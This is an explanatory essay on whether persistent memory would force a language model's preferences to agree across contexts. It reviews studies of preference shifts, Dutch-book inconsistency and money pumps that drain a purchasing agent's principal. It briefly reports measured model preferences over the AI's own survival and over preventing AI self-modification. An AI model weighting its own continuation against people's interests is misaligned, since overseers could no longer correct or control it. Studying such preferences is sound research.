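# Does persistent memory force an AI model's preferences to agree across contexts?

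## What does it mean for context to keep preferences apart?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do AI agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser or a payment account and let it work through a task over many steps. When offered the same choice repeatedly, a model often picks the same option. Here, "preference" means only that stable tendency and doesn't imply that a model feels or experiences anything.

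Preferences can conflict across contexts. Suppose a small company runs a purchasing assistant on a language model, and the assistant values a charging cable at $12 when it helps a buyer in a hurry and at $8 when it helps a bargain hunter. (Valuing the cable at $12 means being willing to buy it for less than that and sell it for more.) A human purchaser who did this would probably run into the discrepancy before long, but the assistant may never do so, because a language model normally starts each task without any memory of the previous one. Developers now give models memories and run agents for weeks, which could expose such conflicts and perhaps end them.

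### How a model works without a past

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text it receives. Ordinary use does not change them. Everything else that shapes an answer comes from the context, the text the model is working from at that moment. This includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. "Context" also refers to the kind of task or setting that this text describes, such as urgent buying or bargain hunting.

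A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the data the model was trained on. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, the small chunks into which a model divides text. That is about 3.5 million characters of English, based on the approximation of 3.5 characters per token in Anthropic's *Glossary*.

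A session is one continuous run of a model on one growing context. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer's software by default resends the entire conversation with every new message, and the model produces its next reply from that transcript, not from a memory of the earlier exchange. The developer can also write the assistant's earlier replies by hand. Someone could add a line to the hurried buyer's transcript in which the assistant prices the cable at $8, and the model would have no separate record to check it against. An optional feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side to save resending text, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it doesn't connect Monday's purchase with Friday's.

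A model of this kind is stateless: its output depends only on its fixed weights and the present context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a language model as a mathematical function that takes a prompt *x* and gives a probability to each possible continuation *y*. With θ for the weights, one can write this as p(y | x; θ). The purchasing assistant's two valuations are then two separate evaluations of one function:

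- p(price | request from a buyer in a hurry; θ)
- p(price | request from a bargain hunter; θ)

The weights are the same in both lines, but consistency depends on how the two lines relate, and a stateless model computes only one of them at a time. Training may happen to have made the prices agree, but nothing checks this when the model answers.

A session also leaves nothing behind in the model. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a stateless baseline in which the internal representation of the text serves the current turn and then disappears. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out that information can also be lost in the middle of a job, when the text outgrows the context window and earlier observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning drop out. Developers often respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation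 with a summary. A summary that keeps "bought the cable" and omits "would have refused to pay more than $8" separates the two valuations about as well as ending the session would.

Compartmentalization occurs when preferences conflict across contexts but stay separate, so that neither affects the other. An assistant that prices the cable at $10 in every context has no conflict to compartmentalize, even if it remembers nothing from one context to the next.

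### When $12 and $8 are a real conflict

The two prices alone don't establish a conflict, because a preference can properly depend on circumstances. A cable that arrives today may be worth $4 more than one that arrives next week. The hurried buyer and the bargain hunter may also be different people spending their own money, in which case a good assistant should follow each person's wishes.

Chance can produce the gap too. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software around it then draws one, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, answers can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of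 addition slightly changes the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. If someone asks the assistant for a price on Monday and again on Friday, any difference between the two answers may be due to chance.

What remains is cross-context inconsistency: ranking or pricing the same options differently in two contexts when nothing relevant to the choice differs.

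Published work already contains most of a test for telling these apart. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task at all. The researchers kept the question the same but added a line before it naming the task and a line after it instructing the model to reason within that task. In the country study, they ran each query 20 times per context to see how much the answers varied when nothing had changed, and they compared the effect of the task with the effects of rewording and temperature. They describe the shifts they found as "structured, not stochastic", and much larger than those the controls produced.

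The same procedure, with one addition, works for the purchasing assistant:

1. Ask for the price 20 times in each context. Suppose the averages are $12 and $8. If single answers typically stray about $1 from their average (a standard deviation of $1), chance would move the difference between the two averages by only about $0.32, and a $4 gap is more than twelve times that. If they stray by $8, the figure is about $2.50, and the gap could easily be luck.
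2. Reword each request without changing its meaning. A gap no bigger than the one rewording causes says little about context.
3. Write the same relevant facts into both requests: whose money it is, the delivery date, the budget, the condition of the cable and the alternatives on sale. Then ask again.

If the gap closes at the third step, the assistant was drawing a reasonable inference from the setting, for example that a buyer in a hurry has a deadline. If the gap stays near $4, the assistant's preferences are inconsistent across contexts.

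The third step requires someone to judge which facts are relevant, and people will disagree about some of them. Trhlik and colleagues handle this differently, by choosing tasks that should have no bearing on the answer. One objection is that a model drafting a Reddit post picks what suits a Reddit post, and that this is no more a preference than an actor's lines are. They reply that a writing task, unlike an instruction to play a character, does not change who the model should act as. The reply seems weaker for their video blog condition, where the model has to speak in the first person as the user. This is less of a problem for purchases, because the same company pays however someone words the request. So suppose the $12 and the $8 are both prices for that company, for the same cable and delivery date, and that the gap remains after all three steps.

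### Two barriers

The two prices stay apart partly because no record carries over between sessions, a gap we call the session barrier. The $12 valuation isn't saved when the hurried purchase ends, so the bargain-hunting session starts with no trace of it.

The other barrier is in the weights, where different contexts activate different dispositions. Models first learn by predicting huge amounts of text written by people with different values. Trhlik and colleagues give the example of Reddit, whose users are very unlike the general population. Later training turns the model into an assistant, but they argue that it mostly changes style and leaves the underlying values largely intact. They also cite evidence that different contexts activate different subsets of the features a model has learned. If so, a request full of deadlines draws on patterns from text in which people pay for speed, and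 a request full of discounts draws on patterns from text in which people haggle. The same weights store both sets of patterns, which don't need to be consistent with each other.

It is not yet known how strong this weights barrier is. Anthropic has proposed a "persona selection model", in which early training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. If the same character answers in every setting, that is some reason to expect its preferences to agree. That reason is much weaker if the setting can bring out other characters, or different sides of the same one.

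Persistent memory is information that someone stores outside a session, or trains into the weights after deployment, and that affects later sessions. Its simplest form is the memory note, a short text that an agent writes for its own later sessions. Suppose the assistant writes "this cable is worth $8" after helping the bargain hunter and reads the note when the next urgent request arrives. The sessions are no longer separate, though the weights haven't changed. Since output depends on the whole context, the note may well lower the price, but the words about hurry are still in the context and push it toward $12.

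A model can have a lesson in its notes and still not act on it. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes how Claude wrote lessons to files that it could read at the start of every conversation, yet kept making the same mistakes, including one bug that came up five times. This is a single developer's account, and it concerns coding habits rather than prices. Training on the notes would act on the weights barrier directly, but its side effects would be less predictable than those of a text file.

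A remark in *Eli's shortform feed*, a feed of short posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises both problems. It is probably by Eli Tyre, since it seems to open a thread and only he can start threads in that feed. Tyre works at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, and used to teach reasoning techniques at the Center for Applied Rationality. He is concerned that Claude does not update after training, whereas a person who regrets something can reflect on it and act differently afterwards. He asks whether any integration of Claude's conflicting parts happens in the context window and is then lost. He grants that Claude can write memory files but doubts that they are enough. In his own case, he thinks, a note from an earlier self does very little unless the later self is already committed to heeding it.

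That is a comparison with one person's introspection, so it can't show how a model will treat its notes. It does show what memory would have to do to make preferences agree. The conflict has to come up, something has to resolve it, and the resolution has to guide choices in later sessions where the original inclination is as strong as ever.

### The argument in five steps

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gave an early version of the argument that memory would push a model toward consistent preferences. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.) An agent that reflects on its values and stores its conclusions might gradually become more coherent, which Herd calls "value crystallization". Herd's version relies on reflection alone, while the argument examined here adds outside pressure from people who profit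 when the model's preferences conflict.

1. A model's preferences differ by context, even when nothing relevant to the choice differs. *Do models without memory prefer different things in different contexts?*
2. Statelessness hides this. Neither session contains the other's price, so the model has nothing to compare, and a user who sees one session has no reason for suspicion. This much follows from how stateless models work. How much of the hiding ends when a model gets a memory depends on what the memory holds. *What do memory systems carry from one context to another?*
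3. Memory and long tasks bring the conflicting preferences together. An always-on agent, which keeps working across many sessions with its own memory, tools and tasks, has one budget and one stock of cables for both kinds of request. *How does memory from one task change choices in another?*
4. Exploiters notice the conflict, or the agent itself does. A trader who sells the cable to the assistant for $11 in an urgent session and buys it back for $9 in a bargain session gains $2 each time round. *How can someone profit from preferences that differ by context?* And, since a possible trade is not yet an actual one: *What have weeks-long deployments shown?*
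5. The resulting losses force reconciliation, a change that makes the conflicting preferences themselves agree. *Can an agent avoid exploitation without making its preferences agree? Does being exploited make people more consistent? Would the pressure change the model itself, and toward which preferences?*

The fifth step is the most demanding. Reconciliation would mean the assistant comes to value the cable at one price, perhaps $10, in both contexts. But the company could instead give the assistant a rule never to pay more for a cable than it last sold one for. The trader could then no longer make $2, and the assistant would still value the cable at $12 for a buyer in a hurry and $8 for a bargain hunter.

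## Do models without memory prefer different things in different contexts?

They do, though large models rank outcomes in roughly the same order whatever task they are doing. Their choices between closely ranked outcomes change a good deal from task to task, and so do the rates at which they trade one thing for another, which are what matter in buying and selling. The reason for these changes is less clear. A model may prefer different things when it writes a Reddit post, or it may only guess that its user wants a different answer.

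### The case for one set of preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for stable preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The models answered each question without seeing their other answers.

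The researchers wanted to know whether a utility function could summarize the choices. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Because a model's answers vary, they treated the utility of each outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

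Φ is the standard normal cumulative curve, which maps 0 to 50% and large positive numbers to nearly 100%. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

This description fit larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. No session had access to another's answers, so the agreement between answers must come from the weights.

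*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews similar evidence about purchases. In a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. Its choices averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means a single utility function could explain all of them. But Andrews also reports Wen's 2025 finding that choices became much less consistent when the prompt gave the model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

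Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the context of a question affected the models' preferences. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, relabeled the options, and placed long software engineering logs before the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed. But none of these variations made the choice part of a task. When a question about kayaks follows a software log, nothing indicates that the log is relevant to the answer.

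### Putting the question inside a task

Trhlik and colleagues tested that missing case with the four writing tasks and the no-task condition described earlier. Each model could reason within the task for up to 768 tokens before choosing an option. Two studies together produced more than 1.2 million decisions.

In the first study, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were measurable. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts by more than chance would explain. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 (37%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 15 at the 5% threshold they used. The share was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for the measurable traits.

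Relative to their own averages, all five models were more favorable to countries of the Global South when writing a video blog script, and more favorable to countries of the Global North when they had no task. Earlier studies, including *Utility Engineering*, used the no-task condition, which seems to be another context with its own slant rather than a neutral baseline.

The second study repeated the design of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes, covering money, human lives, animals, world events and the AI's own situation. The broad ordering was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. World events, which include extremes such as nuclear war, were the most stable. Trade-offs between human lives, between animals, and over the AI's own survival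 were among the least stable.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between outcomes. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by the other's. They then compared each pair's largest and smallest rates across the five contexts. For the median pair, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models.

| Model | Country comparisons that differed (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in exchange rates |
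|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video blog script and for none in the other three contexts.

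The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so random error in the estimates tends to push it up. Comparing contexts two at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55, which seems a better guide to what happens when an agent moves from one task to another. This is close to the 1.5-fold gap between the purchasing assistant's prices of $8 and $12, although lives and lottery-sized sums are very different from charging cables. Some ratios are much larger (above 38 for the top 5% of pairs), probably because one of the outcomes has a utility close to zero.

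### What the controls rule out

Trhlik and colleagues ran their rewording and temperature controls on Llama 3.3 70B, using the country questions. Rewording produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce at a 5% significance threshold. Changing the task on the same model produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), so neither wording nor sampling randomness can explain most of the shift for this model.

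They ran these two controls on only one model, which was not Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 20 repetitions per context reduce the effect of randomness on the Claude result, but not the effect of wording. Three out of 30 is also a small count, so the true effect of rewording could be noticeably larger or smaller than 10%.

A bigger limitation is that the design cannot distinguish a changed preference from a changed guess about the user. A model that keeps its ranking of countries but infers that Reddit readers want something more provocative would give the same "A" or "B" as one whose ranking had changed. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their conclusion holds whatever the cause. That seems right for their purpose of warning that a safety test in one context is weak evidence about behavior in another. The cause matters more here because, if the model is only guessing, one sentence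 about what the user wants could make its answers agree across contexts, and there would be no conflicting preferences for memory to reconcile.

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models have more coherent preferences, yet in the table above the smallest model is the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most. This makes the guessing explanation more plausible, since more capable models may be better at working out what a situation calls for. Five models are too few to establish the trend or explain it. The third step of the cable test would help decide, by putting the same statement of what the user wants into every context and measuring how much of the shift remains. The distinction hardly matters to a trader, who can profit from one buyer's two prices whether they come from a preference or a bad guess.

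Answers about hypothetical choices may not carry over to real ones. *Utility Engineering* mostly relied on stated preferences, as did the experiments modeled on it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models' stated values or preferences differed substantially from what they chose in practice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead had twenty leading models from ten providers choose between tasks and then do the task they chose. Apart from context, choices also vary with the order of the options, the assigned persona and the reasoning settings, according to findings listed in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). An experiment in which an agent spends real money for one buyer in two contexts would be more informative than any of the hypothetical comparisons above.

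### Probabilities that disagree across sessions

Some of the cleanest evidence of inconsistency concerns probabilities, which are beliefs rather than preferences. Their consistency is easier to test because logic determines how they must fit together. For example, the chance that a stock rises and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, so differences in taste or in users' wishes can't explain a violation.

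Probabilities also work as prices. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should be willing to pay or accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If their probabilities are inconsistent, a trader can profit whatever happens by trading a combination of these tickets with them, called a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this to measure inconsistency in 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They asked 14 such questions about each stock, each in a separate session, to imitate users who share no context. Then they computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked.

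In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a trader could buy the two separate tickets, sell the combined one, and keep the difference of about 0.033, because the payouts always cancel. With three equal bets totaling one dollar, the profit is about 1.1 cents.

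Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. So the newer frontier models in the sample did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five passes 95% of the time, so chance was not the main cause, at least for that model.

Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%, raised the guaranteed profit by up to an order of magnitude. The largest increases came from a remark that the requester's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from an expression of optimism. A tenfold increase on 0.2 cents is still only about 2 cents, and they tested the notes only on GPT-OSS-120B. They also attached the same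 note to all 14 questions, so the higher profit shows that the answers became less consistent with each other, not that they differed between a session that mentions coffee and one that doesn't.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the inconsistency shrank to about the size of a rounding error. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make these probabilities agree when they appear together, but it can't compare them across separate sessions.

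Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this comparison more directly, using forecasting questions about politics, technology and culture. They built 30 scenarios around three probability rules, such as the rule that a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. They gave the scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, their answers allowed a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

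Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation that separate conversations could share. Their results are good evidence for the session barrier, but weaker evidence that putting answers side by side changes a model's beliefs. A model that has just written "40%" can calculate a compatible number for the next question, and the next conversation will still start from the same weights.

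### How training on many authors could cause it

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) presents a small model of how a single set of weights can give different answers to the same question, even if training works perfectly.

Suppose the training text has two authors who write equally often. Author 1 always asserts that a certain cable will last two years, and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and casually otherwise, while author 2 does the reverse. The number ρ (rho) measures how strongly style goes with author, from 0, where style gives no information about who is writing, to 1, where it identifies the author.

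In its first and longest phase, training penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A model minimizes this penalty by matching the true frequencies in the training text, given the context. In a formal context, it should therefore assert that the cable will last exactly as often as formal text comes from author 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(author 1 | formal) = [½ · (1 + ρ)/2] / [½ · (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ · (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

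By the same calculation, P(author 1 | casual) = (1 − ρ)/2.

With ρ = 0.2, the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the cable will last when asked formally and 0.4 when asked casually. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the cable lasts. A trader can buy one from the model for $0.40 in the casual context and sell one back for $0.60 in the formal context. If the cable lasts, the two $1 payouts cancel, and if it breaks, neither ticket pays, so the trader keeps $0.20 either way. In general, the guaranteed profit is ρ.

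Each answer is coherent by itself. In the formal context, the model gives 0.6 to "will last" and 0.4 to "will not last", which add up to 1. The answers conflict only across contexts, which the training penalty never compares. More data or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 0.6 and 0.4. Dragonevskiy concludes that removing the gap requires an additional training term that compares answers across contexts.

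The theorem covers only a very simple corpus and the first phase of training. Real authors disagree about many things at once, and later training could shrink or widen the gap. The argument is also about beliefs, and though extending it to preferences seems natural, the theorem doesn't establish this.

Dragonevskiy also measured four small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters before giving them any additional training. He compared their probabilities for the same statement when he asked a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked was:

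- 0.151 for Qwen2.5 1.5B
- 0.021 for Qwen2.5 3B
- 0.064 for Qwen2.5 7B
- 0.070 for SmolLM3 3B

These figures are half the gap between the two prices, because the trader splits each unit of stake between buying and selling. On this scale, the $0.20 profit in the example would be 0.1. So the 1.5-billion-parameter model's probabilities differed by about 0.30 on average between formats.

Dragonevskiy points out that the figures fit the theorem but don't test it. He had planned to measure inconsistency within a single format, which was negligible in all four models, and looked at the gap between formats only afterwards. The two formats also differ in language, so the measurement doesn't show which of the two matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the inconsistency between formats was concentrated in comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths and was absent for capital cities. This suggests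 that the format affects the answer mainly when the model doesn't know it, rather than in general.

### Several rankings in one model

If training blends many authors, a model's preferences might show signs of more than one ranking even when the context stays the same. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such signs in seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They also answered factual questions about city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

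All seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested broke a consistency rule more often than noise could explain, even with the wording and the order of options fixed. Under the rule, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The rule follows from the usual assumption, which *Utility Engineering* shares, that a model has one ranking and that inconsistent answers are noise around it. GPT-OSS 20B broke the rule when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

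Their test assumes that the noise is the same for every option. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the 80% rule while having only one ranking. The statistical result therefore doesn't strictly refute *Utility Engineering*. An outright cycle like the one with the athlete does conflict with a single ranking, but *Utility Engineering* found that such cycles are rare in the largest models.

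As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture, in which the model first draws one of several consistent rankings at random and then chooses by it. The mixture usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and populations. Like Dragonevskiy, they suggest that the different rankings come from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, followed by feedback from many human raters.

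The number of rankings varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly the method's maximum of five for the car dilemmas, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one there but about three for jokes. Some of this variation has nothing to do with values. For example, when comparing populations, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues also caution that correlated errors across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that nobody has confirmed the rankings by looking inside the models.

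If the rankings are real, a context could change a model's preferences by making one of the rankings more likely. That would connect these results with the shifts Trhlik and colleagues found, but neither group tested this.

### Is it a mistake to take style into account?

An obvious objection to Dragonevskiy's argument is that the model in his example does nothing wrong. In the training text, a formal style is evidence about who is writing, and a good reasoner uses evidence. The model is no more inconsistent than a doctor who gives different diagnoses for different symptoms.

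Dragonevskiy accepts the premise but replies that style stops being evidence once people use the model. Users choose freely whether to ask in English or Russian, formally or casually, and their choice has no bearing on whether the cable will last. He applies the one-price requirement only to versions of a question that the deployer has declared to mean the same thing. On this view, the model faithfully simulates its training text, but its users need a consistent assistant.

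The reply depends on that declaration, and deployers can get it wrong. Andrews recommends checking a model's consistency only within a fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities in different roles. Many real contexts mix role, evidence and style, so the cable test states the same facts in both requests. The urgent wording then adds no information about what the cable is worth, though such wording usually did in the model's training text.

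## How can someone profit from preferences that differ by context?

A trader can buy a good from the agent in the context where the agent values it least, then sell it back in the context where the agent values it most. Suppose the company owns one charging cable, has $100 to spend, and lets its purchasing assistant both buy and sell stock. The assistant still values the cable at $8 in bargain sessions and $12 in urgent ones.

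| Step | Cables | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | $100 |
| In a bargain session, the assistant sells the cable for $8 | 0 | $108 |
| In an urgent session, it buys the cable back for $12 | 1 | $96 |
| After ten such rounds | 1 | $60 |

Each round leaves the company with the same cable and $4 less. The assistant would be indifferent to trading at exactly $8 and $12, so in practice the trader buys at $8.01, sells at $11.99, and keeps $3.98. A series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences is called a money pump. With the same two valuations, the company would make money if someone sold it cables for $7 and bought them for $13, but nobody who knows both prices will offer that.

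A money pump can also work on rankings alone. Say the company stocks braided, flat and coiled cables, and the assistant prefers braided to flat, flat to coiled, and coiled to braided, each by more than $1. The company starts with a coiled cable.

1. The assistant gives the trader the coiled cable and $1 for a flat one.
2. It gives the flat cable and $1 for a braided one.
3. It gives the braided cable and $1 for a coiled one.

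The company has its coiled cable back and has lost $3. Differences between contexts can produce this kind of cycle even when the assistant is consistent within each one. It might rank braided over flat over coiled in urgent sessions, and coiled over braided in bargain sessions. The assistant would then pass a consistency test run within either context.

Economists measure this kind of loss for ordinary purchases at varying prices. Andrews explains that money pump indices estimate how much money an adversary could in principle extract from a buyer, and that they are above zero exactly when no single utility function could explain the buyer's choices.

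### What the trader needs

Inconsistent preferences are not enough for a profit. Three other things have to be in place.

- **Access to both contexts.** A supplier who deals only with urgent requests can overcharge, but can't buy the cable back cheaply. Sometimes wording is enough to gain access, if the trader can present one offer as a last-minute rescue and another as a clearance deal.
- **Something of value that persists between the contexts.** Here it is the cable and the money, and it could also be a binding promise. Andrews and Sarkar describe the guaranteed profits in their forecasting experiment as a measure of incoherence and not as financial returns, because nobody can trade against those forecasts.
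- **Terms that the agent will accept again.** The gap must also exceed the trader's costs. If shipping costs the trader $2.50 each way, a $4 gap is worthless. An assistant that can buy but not sell is safe from the round trip, though it may still pay $12 for something it could have had for $8.

The trader only has to remember one rule ("buy in bargain sessions, sell in urgent ones") and have somewhere to keep the cable between buying and selling it. The agent doesn't have to remember anything, because the cable and the cash stay in the company's storeroom and bank account between sessions.

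A stateless agent still loses money, but it can't see the loss. In the bargain session, the assistant sells a cable it values at $8 for $8.01. In the urgent session, it buys a cable it values at $12 for $11.99. Each trade gains one cent by the assistant's valuation at the time, so the $3.98 loss appears only when someone adds the two trades together.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this for a predictor that values a payoff differently now from how it expects to value it after updating. A bettor can then offer the predictor a sequence of contracts that each look fair at the time but together guarantee it a loss. If the bets can't exceed what the predictor can pay, the largest guaranteed loss is D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between two predictive distributions (the largest difference in the probability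 they give to any event). With D = 0.2, the largest guaranteed loss is one sixth of its initial wealth. The cable trade has no such limit, because the trader can repeat it until the cash runs out.

### Who loses the money

The model doesn't own the cable or the $100. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can extract wealth from the principal, meaning the person or firm the model acts for. The principal is usually the user for a personal shopping agent and the operator for an automated shop.

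Losses don't by themselves force the model's preferences to agree. After ten rounds the company has lost $40, but the model's weights haven't changed. The company has to make any correction, and to do that it must first notice the pattern in its accounts and then decide what to change. It has a reason to do so, but it may prefer a spending limit to a new model.

The money pump works only if the same principal is on both sides of the trade. If the urgent session and the bargain session serve different people, there may be no exploitation. One person was happy to sell at $8 and another was happy to pay $12, so the trader is an ordinary middleman. A platform that serves both customers might have matched them directly and let them share the $4, but neither has suffered a sure loss.

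Persistent memory can expose an agent to repeated losses, but it can also help the agent notice them. An always-on agent may have its own budget, stock and unfinished deals, and a trader can come back to it week after week. Each loss also limits the agent's later work, since an agent with $60 left can buy less than one with $100. But the agent's memory may also record the trades that caused the loss. An agent that reads "sold cable, $8" and "bought same cable, $12" together has enough information to spot the problem, while it could learn very little from a balance of $96.

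A memory that retrieves the wrong records may not help. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about an event and its opposite in the same prompt, the guaranteed profit fell, but it rose when they paired events with a looser logical connection. The experiment covers only probabilities and one model, but it suggests that an agent needs to see the specific choices that conflict, not just more context.

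### Losing money without a trader

The company can lose money even if nobody is trying to take it. For example, three urgent requests might arrive on the same day, and the assistant might handle each in a separate session and buy a spare cable every time, although the office needs only one. Each purchase is sensible on its own, and the assistant values a first spare cable at the same price in every session.

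Economists use the term "narrow bracketing" for making each choice as if it were the only one. A stateless agent has to do this across sessions unless someone puts its other choices into its context, because it keeps no memory of them.

In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to make two hypothetical decisions.

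| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| First | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| Second | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Most people were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid a loss, and 73% chose A and D. Adding the outcomes gives:

- **A and D:** a 25% chance to gain $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760
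- **B and C:** a 25% chance to gain $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750

B and C together offer the same odds as A and D, with $10 more in either case, but only 3% of people chose B and C. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose B and C.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that anyone who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple, independent decisions, unless their preferences have constant absolute risk aversion. Constant absolute risk aversion means that adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble never changes how much the person would give up to avoid the risk.

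The proof uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the certain sum the person finds equally good. Suppose a gamble L has premium π₁, and a second gamble, which pays the same as L plus a fixed amount, has a smaller premium π₂.

1. Offer L against a certain sum just above what the person thinks L is worth. They take the certain sum and give up almost π₁ on average.
2. Offer the second gamble against a certain sum just below what they think it is worth. They take the gamble, although the certain sum would have cost them only slightly more than π₂ on average.
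3. Reverse both choices. The person still faces one gamble with the same spread of outcomes, but is better off by almost π₁ − π₂.

Tversky and Kahneman's problem fits this pattern because B is D with $1,000 added to each outcome. Someone who chooses A over B and D over C gives up $10 on average to avoid a risk in the first choice, but won't give up anything to avoid the same risk in the second.

The exception for constant risk aversion protects people only when the gambles are independent. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that if the gambles depend on the same events, a narrow bracketer is safe only if they are neutral about risk. The exception also assumes the same attitude to risk in every choice, which may not hold for a language model. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model prompts that induced emotions. With fear, the model almost never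 gambled. With anger, it gambled more, even when the certain sum was worth more than the gamble's average payout.

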